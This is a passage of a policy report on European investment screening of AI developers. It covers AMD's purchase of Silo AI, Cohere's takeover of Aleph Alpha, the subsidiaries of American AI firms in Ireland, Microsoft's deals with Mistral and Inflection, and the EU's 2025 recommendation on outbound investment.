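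A compromise would be to extend the procedure for listed companies to unlisted AI developers, with a trigger at 10% of the votes and a first answer within ten business days. Jeantet has argued for a similar fast track for start-up funding, although it did not propose a lower threshold. The delay would be short for most investors, but the trigger could miss important ones. At a valuation of €21 billion, 10% of Mistral costs €2.1 billion, or 70% of what the company raised in September 2026, and Samsung may well have invested less than that. A trigger based on board seats, vetoes and supply contracts would probably catch more of the investors that matter, but it would also lead to more arguments about who has to file.

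## Full takeovers of European AI developers in Finland and Germany

A full takeover gives the buyer all the votes, so it can redirect the research, move the staff and copy the models. A government therefore doesn't first have to work out how much influence the buyer has gained, as it does with a minority stake like Samsung's in Mistral. The American chipmaker AMD bought Finland's Silo AI in 2024, and the Canadian developer Cohere agreed in 2026 to take over Germany's Aleph Alpha.

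### AMD's purchase of Silo AI

AMD announced on 10 July 2024 that it would buy Silo AI, a Helsinki company, for about $665 million in cash, and completed the purchase 33 days later, on 12 August. Silo AI had around 300 AI specialists, who mostly built systems for business customers such as Allianz, Philips and Rolls-Royce. The price was about $2.2 million per specialist, so AMD was probably paying mainly for the team and its know-how.

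Silo AI also trained language models for European languages, called Poro and Viking. It developed Poro with researchers at the University of Turku on LUMI, a publicly funded Finnish supercomputer that runs on AMD chips. Poro has 34 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies these two figures by six:

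6 × (34 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations

That is above the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, but only a fiftieth of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Silo AI was a serious model developer, but not a frontier one.

### Did Finland examine the deal?

Finland's Act on the Monitoring of Foreign Corporate Acquisitions does not list AI. A foreign buyer needs advance approval from the economy ministry if the target makes military or dual-use goods, or supplies critical products or services to the authorities responsible for the security of Finnish society. The thresholds are 10%, one third and one half of the votes. If the target is important to society in some other way, a buyer from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) may file voluntarily. The ministry can demand information within three months of learning about such a deal.

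Whether AMD had to file therefore depended on Silo AI's customers. The customers Silo AI advertised were mostly industrial companies, which suggests that filing was voluntary, but one contract with a Finnish security authority could have made it compulsory.

The ministry has six weeks from a complete filing to open a further examination, and if it does nothing, the law treats the deal as approved. AMD closed the deal less than five weeks after it was announced, but that doesn't rule out a filing, because AMD could have filed before the announcement or received an early answer.

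No Finnish approval of the purchase, or condition on it, appears to be public. If AMD filed and the ministry cleared the deal, officials at least considered an American owner for the country's best-known AI laboratory and found no danger to a key national interest, the test in Finnish law. If nobody filed, the sale is not evidence of how Finland would judge such an owner. Either way, it is probably too late to reopen the matter, because the 15-month period for comments under the 2019 regulation ended in November 2025 and the 2026 regulation does not apply retroactively to completed deals.

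A similar sale after January 2028 might not need approval under EU law either. Poro's training compute is too low for the systemic-risk entry, so approval would depend on whether the company's models were suitable for defence or space, or whether it built products on another developer's systemic-risk model. The second condition could plausibly apply, because Silo AI built AI systems for other companies.

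### What Finland could have kept

Silo AI had already published Poro's weights under a licence that allows commercial use, so they needed no protection. Finland and everyone else could keep using the model regardless of who owned the company.

Finnish authorities could have done more about unpublished work and customers' data if they had a security reason. They could have restricted AMD's access to sensitive projects or required Silo AI to keep serving a public customer. They might also have required AMD to keep the laboratory in Finland if a security authority relied on it.

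Staff are harder to retain through screening conditions, which bind the buyer and the company but do not stop employees from resigning. AMD's engineers also learn from their new colleagues by working with them. Peter Sarlin, Silo AI's co-founder and chief executive, stayed on to lead the team inside AMD. In 2025 he also became co-leader of OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded project to build open language models, so some of the expertise continued to serve European public research under American ownership. Later that year the Finnish state's investment company and Nokia invested in NestAI, a Finnish defence AI company that Sarlin backed. Sarlin's involvement in these European projects did not require a screening condition, and no condition could have guaranteed it.

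### The German test: what a product can be used for

Unlike Finland, Germany names AI in its screening rules. Section 55a of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance lists 27 kinds of company, and since May 2021 the thirteenth has been developers and manufacturers of certain AI products, including software. The product must use AI to solve specific practical problems and be able to optimise its own algorithms. It must also be usable to do at least one of the following automatically:

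- carry out cyberattacks
- impersonate people in order to spread targeted disinformation
- analyse voice communications, or identify people remotely by their biometric features, for surveillance suited to internal repression
- analyse data on people's movements, locations, communications or activities for the same kind of surveillance

An investor from outside the EU and EFTA must notify the economy ministry when it acquires at least 20% of the voting rights in such a company, and may not complete the deal until the ministry clears it. Officials can also examine a smaller stake if extra board seats, vetoes or information rights give the investor comparable influence.

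The German test ignores compute, unlike the EU's. Aleph Alpha's Pharia-1-LLM-7B, a language model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. That is far below the systemic-risk threshold under EU law. But someone could use the model to write hundreds of posts in the voice of a real politician, which looks like the impersonation for disinformation that the German test covers.

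The rest of the German definition fits a language model less well. A general-purpose model does not obviously solve "specific" problems. Its parameters also normally stay fixed once it is in use, so a buyer's lawyer could argue that it cannot optimise its own algorithms. The ministry could reply that training counts as such optimisation. This seems the better reading, because otherwise the entry would exclude most modern AI products, including many of the surveillance systems it explicitly targets.

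| Product of the company being bought | German AI entry | EU compulsory list from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Pharia-1-LLM-7B | Probably covered | Covered only if suitable for defence or space |
| Language model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations | Probably covered | Covered, unless the Commission has accepted a rebuttal |
| Face-recognition system for mass surveillance | Covered | Probably not covered, because it is not general-purpose |
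| Legal assistant built on another company's systemic-risk model | Depends on what users can make it do | Covered on a literal reading |

The German test tracks possible misuse more closely than the compute figure does, and it catches dangerous products that need little compute. But its phrase "can be used" now covers almost any competent language model, including many whose foreign owners would raise no concern. The compute figure is cruder but much easier to check. Germany may keep its own entry alongside the EU list after January 2028.

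### The planned Investment Screening Act

German screening rules are split between the Foreign Trade and Payments Act and the ordinance. In 2023 the economy ministry began work on a separate Investment Screening Act to combine them. Officials also considered covering some licensing agreements, through which a foreign company can obtain technology without buying a share. The governing coalition collapsed in November 2024 before a bill reached parliament, and the act is still only planned.

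The 2026 regulation gives Germany a deadline for at least part of this work. For example, the ministry has two months to decide whether to open an in-depth investigation, but EU law will allow only 45 days. Extending the rules to licensing would be the more important change for AI. A foreign company that licenses a developer's unreleased weights gets much of what a buyer would get, but section 55a covers acquisitions and does not apply to such a license.

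### Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was once Germany's main hope for a rival to OpenAI. It raised about $126 million in venture funding, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Its investors included the German companies Bosch and SAP and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. By 2026, Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, was a major shareholder.

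Aleph Alpha had given up large language models for specialised business applications before Cohere bought it, according to Reuters' *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* (2026). The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had lost the post of chief executive a few months earlier. The company still trains smaller models, and in October 2026 it presented Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry.

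Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan on 24 April 2026 and signed a binding agreement on 16 September. They call the deal a merger, but The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* reported that Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% of the combined company. At the reported valuation of $20 billion, the other 10% would be worth about $2 billion. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg.

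In Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the companies announced that Schwarz Group would provide €500 million in structured financing as lead investor in Cohere's next funding round. The new company will also offer its services on Schwarz's cloud, STACKIT. Schwarz therefore gains some commercial leverage over the buyer but gives up its position as a major owner of an independent German developer.

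### Where the screening stands

Cohere is Canadian and is acquiring all of Aleph Alpha, so it passes the 20% threshold. If Aleph Alpha's models fall under the AI entry, which seems likely, Cohere must notify the ministry and wait for clearance. If they don't, the ministry can still examine the deal, because German law allows it to review any acquisition of 25% or more by an investor from outside the EU and EFTA. Cohere could also ask for a certificate of non-objection, which would give it legal certainty.

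In September, Cohere described the transaction as subject to "final regulatory approvals", which could mean merger control, investment screening or both. Riehl (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the companies expected to close by the end of the year. By late November, no screening clearance or condition was public. The deal is therefore best described as pending rather than as examined and approved by Germany.

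A refusal looks very unlikely. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, attended the April announcement with his Canadian counterpart and called Canada "more than a partner", as quoted in Heise's *Oh, How Nice It Is With Canada*. The German government is also set to become an anchor customer. The economy ministry runs the screening, but a prohibition needs the consent of the federal government, in which Wildberger sits. The government would therefore be judging a deal it had already endorsed, but approval would not mean the review was careless, since Canada is an ally and the security case against Cohere is weak on its face.

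### A one-euro stake instead of a condition

Germany has also found a way to gain some control through share ownership. Knauth (2026) reported in *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* on 26 November that the federal government planned to buy a stake in Cohere, with extensive special rights, for a symbolic one euro. The finance ministry had approved the purchase, and the government was considering a larger investment.

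According to the digital ministry, Cohere has promised to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. A screening authority could hardly have demanded all of this, because its conditions need a security or public order reason. As a shareholder and a large customer, the government can also bargain for economic promises. The rights also attach to the buyer, whereas screening conditions would start from the German target.

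The strength of the arrangement depends on details the government has not announced, such as whether it can veto the closure of the Heidelberg centre or a later sale of Cohere to an American company. A veto over a sale could matter most, because if a larger group bought Cohere in Toronto, Aleph Alpha would get a new ultimate owner. German screening law covers indirect acquisitions, so the ministry could probably examine the German part of that deal, but it would have much less influence over the rest. EU law may also limit the government's special rights, because the Court of Justice has struck down several golden shares.

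The ministry could still use a screening condition to require Aleph Alpha to keep public authorities' data in Germany and out of reach of staff in Toronto, or to give the authorities copies of Kolibri to run on their own computers. It could also limit the transfer of work done for security agencies.

None of this would keep Aleph Alpha's research separate. Its co-founder, Samuel Weinbach, is to become chief research officer of all of Cohere, and its co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, is to become chief operating officer. Their appointments give Germans real influence in the combined company and bring Aleph Alpha's know-how into it from the first day. A condition that prevented that transfer of know-how would defeat much of the purpose of the deal.

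A veto also could not have given Germany the national frontier developer it once hoped for. Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build the largest models before it agreed to the sale, and blocking the sale would have left Germany with a small independent company that still needed money and customers.

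## American developers in Europe: new offices, contracts and hired teams

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have American parent companies, so investment screening in the EU can cover only what they own in Europe or acquire from European companies. Their European subsidiaries mostly seem to sell and support the parent's models. An American company can also gain influence over a European developer, or hire its team, without buying shares.

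### What the European subsidiaries do

OpenAI set up OpenAI Ireland Limited in Dublin in March 2023. Its *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 describe a service company with an average of 17 people, including directors. Its American parent covered its costs plus a margin, and the company acted as an agent in contracts with customers. It owned €138,646 in equipment, fittings and office improvements. Its balance sheet lists no intangible assets, which suggests that the models belong to the American side of the group.

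OpenAI Ireland has a larger legal role than its size suggests. It has provided OpenAI's services directly to users in the EU since 15 February 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*. It also reports to regulators under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows.

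OpenAI's Dublin office had 60 employees in February 2026, working in engineering, sales, privacy, user support, finance and human resources (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT developer OpenAI hires new sales chief for EMEA hub in Dublin*, 2026). By October it had more than 120, and OpenAI had announced at least 450 new jobs in Ireland. The first 250 are in much the same functions, plus legal work (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expands Dublin presence with 250 new roles*). The other 200 come with OpenAI's second Applied AI Lab (Stan, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*, 2026).

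The name suggests that the lab will build products on existing models instead of training new ones. That would still be AI development, but it could change how screening law treats the subsidiary. Euronews' *OpenAI opens Madrid office to speed up ChatGPT expansion* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's other EU offices include Paris, Munich and Madrid.

Anthropic is also hiring in Dublin, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is adding 250 jobs in Dublin as Ireland loses tech roles*, but it has chosen Zurich for a larger research site. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Anthropic mietet in Zürich 2.500 Quadratmeter Bürofläche* that the company is renting 2,500 square metres there for AI research. Conzett (2026) reports in *Anthropic baut Zürcher Standort laut Bericht deutlich aus* that this is enough for about 150 workplaces. EU screening law does not apply to the site because Switzerland is outside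 the EU.

Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. But Google opened an AI centre in Paris in February 2024 for about 300 researchers and engineers. Of the three companies, Google therefore has the clearest record of AI research inside the EU.

### A new laboratory needs no approval under EU law

From January 2028, a foreign company will need prior authorisation to buy a European laboratory that trains systemic-risk models, but not to build one. Article 4(17) of the 2026 regulation exempts greenfield investments from compulsory approval. The exemption covers new facilities as well as new companies, so OpenAI can add a laboratory to its existing Irish subsidiary without EU-mandated approval.

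The exemption also removes the automatic duty to tell other countries about certain buyers, because that duty applies only to investments on the compulsory list. If a developer controlled by a foreign government opened a laboratory in Lisbon, Portugal would not automatically have to notify anyone.

Under recital 28 of the regulation's preamble, each member state may screen greenfield projects. If it does, the regulation's deadlines and safeguards apply. Ireland has no filing requirement specifically for greenfield projects. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's 2024 guidance for investors, *Inward Investment Screening*, explains that Irish law focuses on purchases of existing companies, although the minister can call in other transactions for review if they seem to threaten security.

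The exemption makes sense because a new laboratory starts with no European technology, customers or government contracts for its owner to misuse, and it brings jobs and expertise. The Irish government is supporting OpenAI's expansion through IDA Ireland, its agency for attracting foreign investment, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin*. The agency belongs to the department that screens investments, so Ireland is unlikely to start requiring approval for new laboratories.

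The exemption leaves a gap because AI expertise moves with people. A new laboratory can recruit a European rival's best researchers within months and gain much of what a takeover would have provided. The exemption would not cover buying a start-up to staff the laboratory, but it places no limit on hiring.

The EU is already stricter about greenfield projects in other industries. *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关* (高, 2026) explains that the Commission's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act would cover them in four sectors, which do not include AI.

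### When the American parent changes owners

If an investment fund owned by a Gulf state bought control of OpenAI in San Francisco, it would also gain indirect control of OpenAI Ireland. Lawyers call this a foreign-to-foreign deal because the buyer and the seller are both from outside the EU.

Irish law can apply to it. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Screening of Third Country Transactions Act 2023* (2023), a deal needs a filing if it meets four tests:

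- An investor from outside the EU, the EEA and Switzerland gains control of a company or asset in Ireland, or crosses 25% or 50% of a company's shares or votes.
- The whole deal, including its foreign parts, is worth at least €2 million.
- The parties do not all have the same controlling owner.
- The deal concerns a sensitive activity, such as AI, data processing or access to personal data.

The law firm Ogier confirms that a purchase of shares in a non-EU company with Irish assets can fall under the Act.

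For the last test, only the Irish part of the business counts. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment says a subsidiary that is just a sales office may not need a filing unless it has access to sensitive data. OpenAI Ireland provides ChatGPT to people across the EU, many of whom presumably discuss their health or politics with it. If the subsidiary holds or can read those conversations, the fund would very probably have to file. The Applied AI Lab could be a second reason to file, because AI is one of the critical technologies covered by the Act.

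A large minority stake in OpenAI might not trigger this duty. The 25% threshold refers to shares in the Irish company's own register, and Mondaq's *Irish FDI screening regime* notes that a change in that register may be necessary for the duty to apply. OpenAI Ireland has issued a single €1 share. If the fund bought 30% of the American parent without gaining control, the registered owner of that share would not change. The minister could still call in the deal within 15 months if there were reasonable grounds to believe it posed a security risk and the fund had gained, for example, an interest in the Irish company.

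If the minister found a risk, the Act would allow the minister to order the company to stop all or part of the deal, sell assets, or block the flow of competitively sensitive information between its parts. Breaking such an order is a crime, punishable by fines of up to €4 million and up to five years in prison.

The order could cover the entire sale of OpenAI, because the Act does not limit it to the Irish part. But Ireland would struggle to enforce such an order against two foreign parties, or to justify it if protecting the Irish subsidiary could solve the problem. A condition that kept European users' data away from the fund would be more realistic.

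None of this gives Ireland control over OpenAI's models. The Act treats an intangible asset as Irish if an Irish company owns, controls or possesses it. The model weights do not qualify if only OpenAI's American companies own, control and possess them. The minister could order the sale of OpenAI Ireland, but the buyer would get leases, staff and customer contracts, and would still need a licence from OpenAI in San Francisco to run ChatGPT.

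Ireland might have more bargaining power than this suggests, because OpenAI wants to keep its European customers and would probably accept reasonable conditions to avoid a dispute. But OpenAI could also go back to serving them from the United States, since its Irish company became their direct provider only in 2024.

Ireland has used its new powers sparingly. In 2025, the system's first year, the government received 102 filings, formally screened 26 deals and called in none, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Screening of Third Country Transactions Act 2023 Annual Report 2025*. Only four of the 26 were in the category for critical technologies and dual-use items. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) notes that Ireland prohibited no deals that year. The firm expects Ireland to adjust the sectors and timetable in its law before January 2028.

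The 2026 regulation does not clearly settle whether EU law covers foreign-to-foreign deals, but the better reading is that it can cover the Gulf fund's purchase of OpenAI shares. The regulation defines a foreign investment as one in which the investor "makes capital available" to an EU company, whereas the fund would pay OpenAI's shareholders. But an investor who buys existing shares in Mistral also pays shareholders rather than the company, and the regulation must cover that purchase. Under the preamble, the exemption for internal reorganisations also does not apply when a new foreign investor gains control of a company further up the ownership chain.

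EU law would require approval only if OpenAI Ireland did research or development in the listed AI technologies, which a sales and support office does not do. But if the Applied AI Lab develops systems based on OpenAI's systemic-risk models, the subsidiary's work would fall under the list. OpenAI needed no EU-mandated approval to open the lab, but the lab could oblige Ireland to screen a later change in OpenAI's ownership.

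### Data centres and cloud providers

AI developers also need data centres, and governments can screen foreign investment in some of these as critical infrastructure. Under the 2026 regulation, a foreign investment in a digital infrastructure company needs prior authorisation if the member state considers that company critical. Each state must base this decision on an assessment of the risks to national security and vital services, and the preamble lists cloud providers among the companies to assess.

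Under Irish guidance, for example, such an assessment considers how many people use the service, which other sectors depend on it, how large the company's market share is and what alternatives customers have. A cloud company that hosts hospital records for half the country would probably be critical, while a warehouse of chips that an American developer uses only for its own research might not be. Infrastructure has been the main concern of Irish screening so far, accounting for 18 of the 26 deals screened in 2025.

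Screening also depends on how the developer obtains its computing power. OpenAI wants its own data centres in Germany, according to Ernicke's *Deutschland-Ausbau*. If it builds one, the greenfield exemption applies, but if it buys a company that already runs one and Germany considers that company critical, it will need approval under EU law.

Renting space in someone else's data centre is probably not an investment under the 2026 regulation. Irish law is broader because it treats the "right to use" an asset as control of it. A long lease on an existing Irish data centre could therefore need a filing if it was worth at least €2 million and met the other tests.

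A legal adviser interviewed by 高 warned that building new facilities is no longer necessarily the safer route for investors, because the Netherlands and Germany are tightening their screening of data centres.

Screening remains effective for longer with data centres than with research teams, because a company cannot move a data centre abroad unnoticed. But approval conditions for a data centre mostly concern its security, customers and continued operation. They would not normally let a government influence how an American tenant trains its models.

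### Microsoft and Mistral: influence through a contract

In February 2024, Microsoft and Mistral announced a multi-year partnership. Mistral got computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to train and run its models, and Microsoft began offering those models to its customers. Microsoft also invested €15 million, which would convert into shares in Mistral's next funding round. That round valued Mistral at €5.8 billion, so €15 million was worth about 0.3% of the company.

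The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked into whether Microsoft's partnership with Mistral amounted to a merger. British merger law can apply when a company gains "material influence" over another's policy, which requires much less than control. In May 2024 the authority decided that Microsoft had not gained such influence and that the partnership did not qualify for investigation.

The British decision was about competition, but the 2026 regulation's test of effective participation is similar, and recital 15 counts contracts and supplier leverage as means of influence. A cloud provider could have such leverage if a developer would have to stop training without the provider's chips. The British finding suggests that Microsoft's position at Mistral in 2024 was weaker than that, but a French authority could disagree.

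Even with recital 15, a supply contract alone is not an investment, because the regulation's definition also requires the investor to make capital available to the company. Without Microsoft's €15 million, its partnership with Mistral would probably have been outside the regulation, even if Mistral had depended on Azure for all its computing.

This makes a very small investment legally important. A foreign cloud company that wants to avoid screening could leave out the shares and use the contract to get what it wants, such as early access to new models or the developer's promise not to use a competitor's cloud. An authority might argue that free or discounted computing is a form of capital, and the definition's phrase "investment of any kind" supports this. The argument is plausible if the cloud company gets shares in return, but much weaker if it only gets a customer.

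Competition law may be better suited to exclusive supply contracts, but it protects competition, not national security. It would not stop a supplier from switching off a developer's computing on a foreign government's orders.

### Microsoft and Inflection: hiring the team

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders of Inflection, an American AI developer, and most of its staff. It also paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Microsoft obtained most of what a buyer would have wanted without buying the company, which continued under new management.

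Seven member states asked the European Commission to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection under EU merger law. The Commission considered the deal a merger in substance, because Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the market. But the deal was too small to meet the EU's turnover thresholds, so the Commission could review it only at the member states' request.

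On 3 September 2024, in a case about the American biotechnology company Illumina, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept a country's request to review a deal if that country lacked the power to review it itself. The seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission ended its review later that month without deciding whether the deal harmed competition.

Inflection was American, so European screening authorities had no European developer to protect. But a foreign company could use the same method on a European developer. For example, an American group could hire 200 researchers from a French developer, pay the developer €600 million for a licence and put the researchers in a new Paris office.

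The 2026 regulation would probably not require approval for the licence, the hiring or the new office. The licence fee pays for technology and is not capital that gives the group a say in the developer's management. The group does not need one, because it already has the models and the people who made them. Hiring is not an investment in the developer, and the new office is a greenfield investment. The result would be different if the group also bought shares or obtained a veto over the developer's decisions as part of a financing deal.

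National law can go further. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment says that a licence to use intellectual property in Ireland may need a filing in some circumstances. An Irish minister could therefore try to block the licence in an Inflection-style deal with a Dublin developer, or keep unreleased models out of it. The minister could not stop the developer's staff from being hired, because the Irish Act excludes ordinary employees from its definition of an undertaking and gives the government no power to prevent them from changing jobs.

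A licence is worth less without the team, so blocking the licence could still make such a deal unattractive. But blocking it might also hurt the developer, which would lose its researchers anyway and get no money for its models.

### Britain's power over technology licences

Britain has already used a law of this kind to block a technology licence. Its National Security and Investment Act covers the acquisition of assets as well as companies, and assets include ideas, information and techniques with economic value. In July 2022, the government prohibited the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. It was the first deal that Britain blocked under the Act. The government was concerned that the technology, which also had civilian uses, could help build military capabilities.

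The Chinese company acquired no shares and was not trying to influence how the university was run, so the licence was not an investment. A government relying only on the powers that the 2026 regulation requires could not have stopped it. The government would have needed a broader national law or export controls.

The case for copying Britain is strong in AI, where a file containing a model's weights can be worth more than the rest of the company. The main objection is that a law on assets could cover many ordinary transactions, since universities and software companies grant licences all the time. Britain limits the burden by requiring filings only for certain investments in companies and other entities. For assets, it relies on voluntary filings and its power to call in deals for review. This keeps costs low for businesses, but officials have to hear about a dangerous licence before they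 can stop it.

A British-style law could let a European government examine the licence in a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, but it would not let the government forbid the researchers to accept the job offers.

### Losing access without a change of owner

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. A European company that had built its product on one of them would have lost access to it for almost three weeks.

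OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request. The Next Web reported that OpenAI won clearance for a broad rollout after weeks of government testing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system for AI models in practice, even though the president's executive order disclaims one.

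Screening could not have prevented the withdrawal. Nobody had bought Anthropic, and its relationship with the US government did not depend on who owned its European offices. The export controls would have applied even if every shareholder had been European, because Anthropic is an American company that develops its models in the United States.

Screening authorities have imposed conditions to protect continued service. Both of Ireland's conditional approvals in 2025 required the target company to maintain its contracts for critical services. Such a condition can stop a new owner from dropping a customer. But if Ireland imposed one on OpenAI's subsidiary and the US government then prohibited the parent from supplying the model, the subsidiary would be legally required to provide a model it no longer had.

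Governments can reduce this dependence when they choose what to buy. A draft plan would let the EU exclude foreign companies from public contracts if they pose security risks, according to Euronews' *Commission to tighten access to EU market as foreign interference concerns rise* (2026). The plan responds to concerns including data transfers and the use of Europe's technological dependence as a weapon. Excluding a supplier could mean that fewer public services rely on a model that Washington might withdraw, though it would not restore access to a model already withdrawn.

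## The 2025 recommendation on European investment in AI abroad

Investment screening applies to foreign investment in Europe, but European companies can also transfer technology when they invest abroad. Suppose a French AI developer sets up a joint venture in Shenzhen with a Chinese company, supplies half the capital and sends ten engineers to train the venture's models. The partner learns how the developer works and may pass that knowledge to the Chinese armed forces. French screening law does not apply, because nobody has bought part of the French company. Export controls may not apply either, if the engineers take only know-how that is not on any control list.

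The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63* (2025) asks member states to review European investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies and to report the risks they find. It gives neither member states nor the Commission any new power to block a deal.

### From the 2023 strategy to the recommendation

The European Economic Security Strategy of June 2023 warned that European investments abroad could leak a few advanced technologies to countries that would use them for military or intelligence purposes. A month later, the Commission set up a group of national experts from export control, investment screening, trade and foreign affairs departments.

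In January 2024, the European Commission's *White Paper on Outbound Investments* explained how these investments could weaken both of the EU's existing controls. A company that needs a licence to export a dual-use item to a country might take the underlying know-how there by opening a laboratory. And if a government stopped a risky investor from buying into a European company, the company could still share its technology with that investor abroad. The joint venture in Shenzhen, for example, could be the French developer's second attempt at a partnership, after France refused to let the Chinese company buy a 30% stake in the developer.

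The Commission had little evidence of how often this happened. Its commercial data for 2013 to 2022 showed about 12,800 mergers and acquisitions by EU companies outside the EU, worth roughly €1.4 trillion, and 26,000 venture capital deals. The white paper values the venture deals at €408 million in total, which must be a misprint because it works out to less than €16,000 per deal. The United States and the United Kingdom were the top destinations in both categories, together receiving at least half the deals and about 70% of the money.

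The data left out new facilities, lacked a price for half the acquisitions and used industry categories that do not identify AI. Member states did not systematically review outbound investments for security risks, although Italy could screen a few kinds under its "golden power" law.

Linklaters' *The long and complex road to EU outbound investment screening* notes that the 2023 strategy had led people to expect details of a measure, whereas the white paper only proposed to gather more information. About 15 business associations responded to the Commission's consultation, and all of them opposed even this monitoring, according to Agence Europe's *Private sector united against controls on outward investments*. The recommendation nevertheless records that respondents agreed on the need to assess potential risks. Other respondents may have been more favourable, but the Commission's summary does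 not indicate how strongly business objected.

The final recommendation was narrower than the white paper. It dropped biotechnology as a separate area and moved the start of the review period from 2019 to 2021. It also dropped an optional review of research partnerships and the recruitment of specialists, which is probably the most important change for AI. Governments should still ask about key staff who move as part of an investment, but the review does not cover an engineer who simply takes a job at a Chinese laboratory.

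### Which investors and deals the review covers

An "EU investor" is any person resident in the EU or any company established there, whatever their nationality or ultimate owner. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary would count as an EU investor if it bought a laboratory in India, but a French citizen living in California would not. The review also covers investments that EU investors make through foreign subsidiaries, holding companies or existing joint ventures.

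The recommendation lists six types of deal. The examples are invented.

| Type of deal | Example in AI |
|---|---|
| Acquisition with effective participation in management or control | A German carmaker buys 30% of a Chinese developer and appoints a director |
| Merger | A Spanish developer and a Brazilian one combine to form a new company |
| Asset transfer | A Dutch developer gives a foreign partner the model weights and training code it needs to start a business |
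| Greenfield investment | A French developer opens its first research subsidiary in Singapore |
| Joint venture | The French developer and its Chinese partner set up the laboratory in Shenzhen |
| Venture capital | A Swedish fund that specialises in AI gives a foreign start-up money, management advice and introductions |

The recommendation covers venture capital only if the investor has expertise in one of the three technologies or has invested in it before. It covers asset transfers only if they are made under a contract, and excludes transfers of individual dual-use products already subject to export controls.

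This list is broader than the 2026 regulation's definition of a foreign investment, because it includes asset transfers in which nobody buys shares. If a European developer sold a foreign company a licence like the one Microsoft bought from Inflection, the sale could fall under the review. The Commission could make the list this broad because a request for information does much less damage to a harmless deal than a compulsory approval procedure.

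The recommendation excludes non-controlling investments that seek only a financial return, so a Danish pension fund can hold 1% of Alibaba without its government reviewing the stake. The Commission left these investments out because it considers them unlikely to help transfer technology. But it also wants to know whether European investment speeds up the development of critical technologies in countries that might misuse them, and passive investment can do that too by paying for chips and salaries.

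The review covers transactions that are new, ongoing or completed since 1 January 2021. Governments may go further back for deals of particular concern.

### Which AI counts

The recommendation covers technology and know-how related to two groups of generative AI systems:

- systems trained with more than 10^25 operations
- systems trained to a significant extent on biological or genomic data, or designed for use in biotechnology, space or defence

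The Parliament and the Council used almost the same wording in their 2025 drafts of the 2026 regulation.

The compute threshold excludes some very capable models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of its training compute is:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

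That is a third of the threshold. A European fund that had bought a large stake and a board seat in DeepSeek at the time could have argued that its investment fell outside the AI part of the review, unless the company had a larger model or one designed for defence.

The definition also covers only generative AI. Software that recognises faces or steers a drone towards a target is usually not generative, so it would probably fall outside the definition even if an army used it. That is strange for a review mainly about military risks, although export controls may cover some of this software.

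One of the other two technologies on the list may cover an AI investment that the AI definition misses. According to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and security risks, Volkswagen's software subsidiary Cariad is a shareholder in Horizon Robotics. Horizon is a Chinese company that designs chips and software for self-driving cars. Its driving software probably doesn't meet the AI definition, but chip design falls under semiconductors, so the stake would be reviewable if it gave Cariad real influence over Horizon.

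### What governments have to find out

Governments should record who is investing, who ultimately owns the parties, how much the deal is worth and which voting rights and technologies it involves. They should also ask about research contracts, licences and any public funding the investor has received for the technology.

Member states then assess each deal's risks using a common method that considers several factors, including how mature the technology is and whether the destination country already has it. These two factors could make many AI deals look harmless. The leading Chinese developers probably know more about AI than most European companies, so a joint venture might bring know-how into Europe.

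Governments can make reporting this information mandatory or voluntary. Under a voluntary system, companies with something to hide are the least likely to report. Sidley's *EU Addresses Technology Leakage Through Outbound Investment Monitoring* (2025) notes that the recommendation does not specify whether governments should review deals before or after completion. Reviewing deals after completion can reveal a pattern, but it is too late to prevent those deals from leaking technology.

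If a government finds a dangerous deal, it has to rely on powers it already has. The recommendation mentions dual-use export controls, which include a "catch-all" power. According to the European Commission's white paper, this power lets an authority tell a company that an unlisted item needs an export licence because the buyer may intend it for certain sensitive uses, such as weapons. A government could use this power against the transfer of a particular model to a weapons laboratory, but it would have to know about the plan in time.

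### What has happened since January 2025

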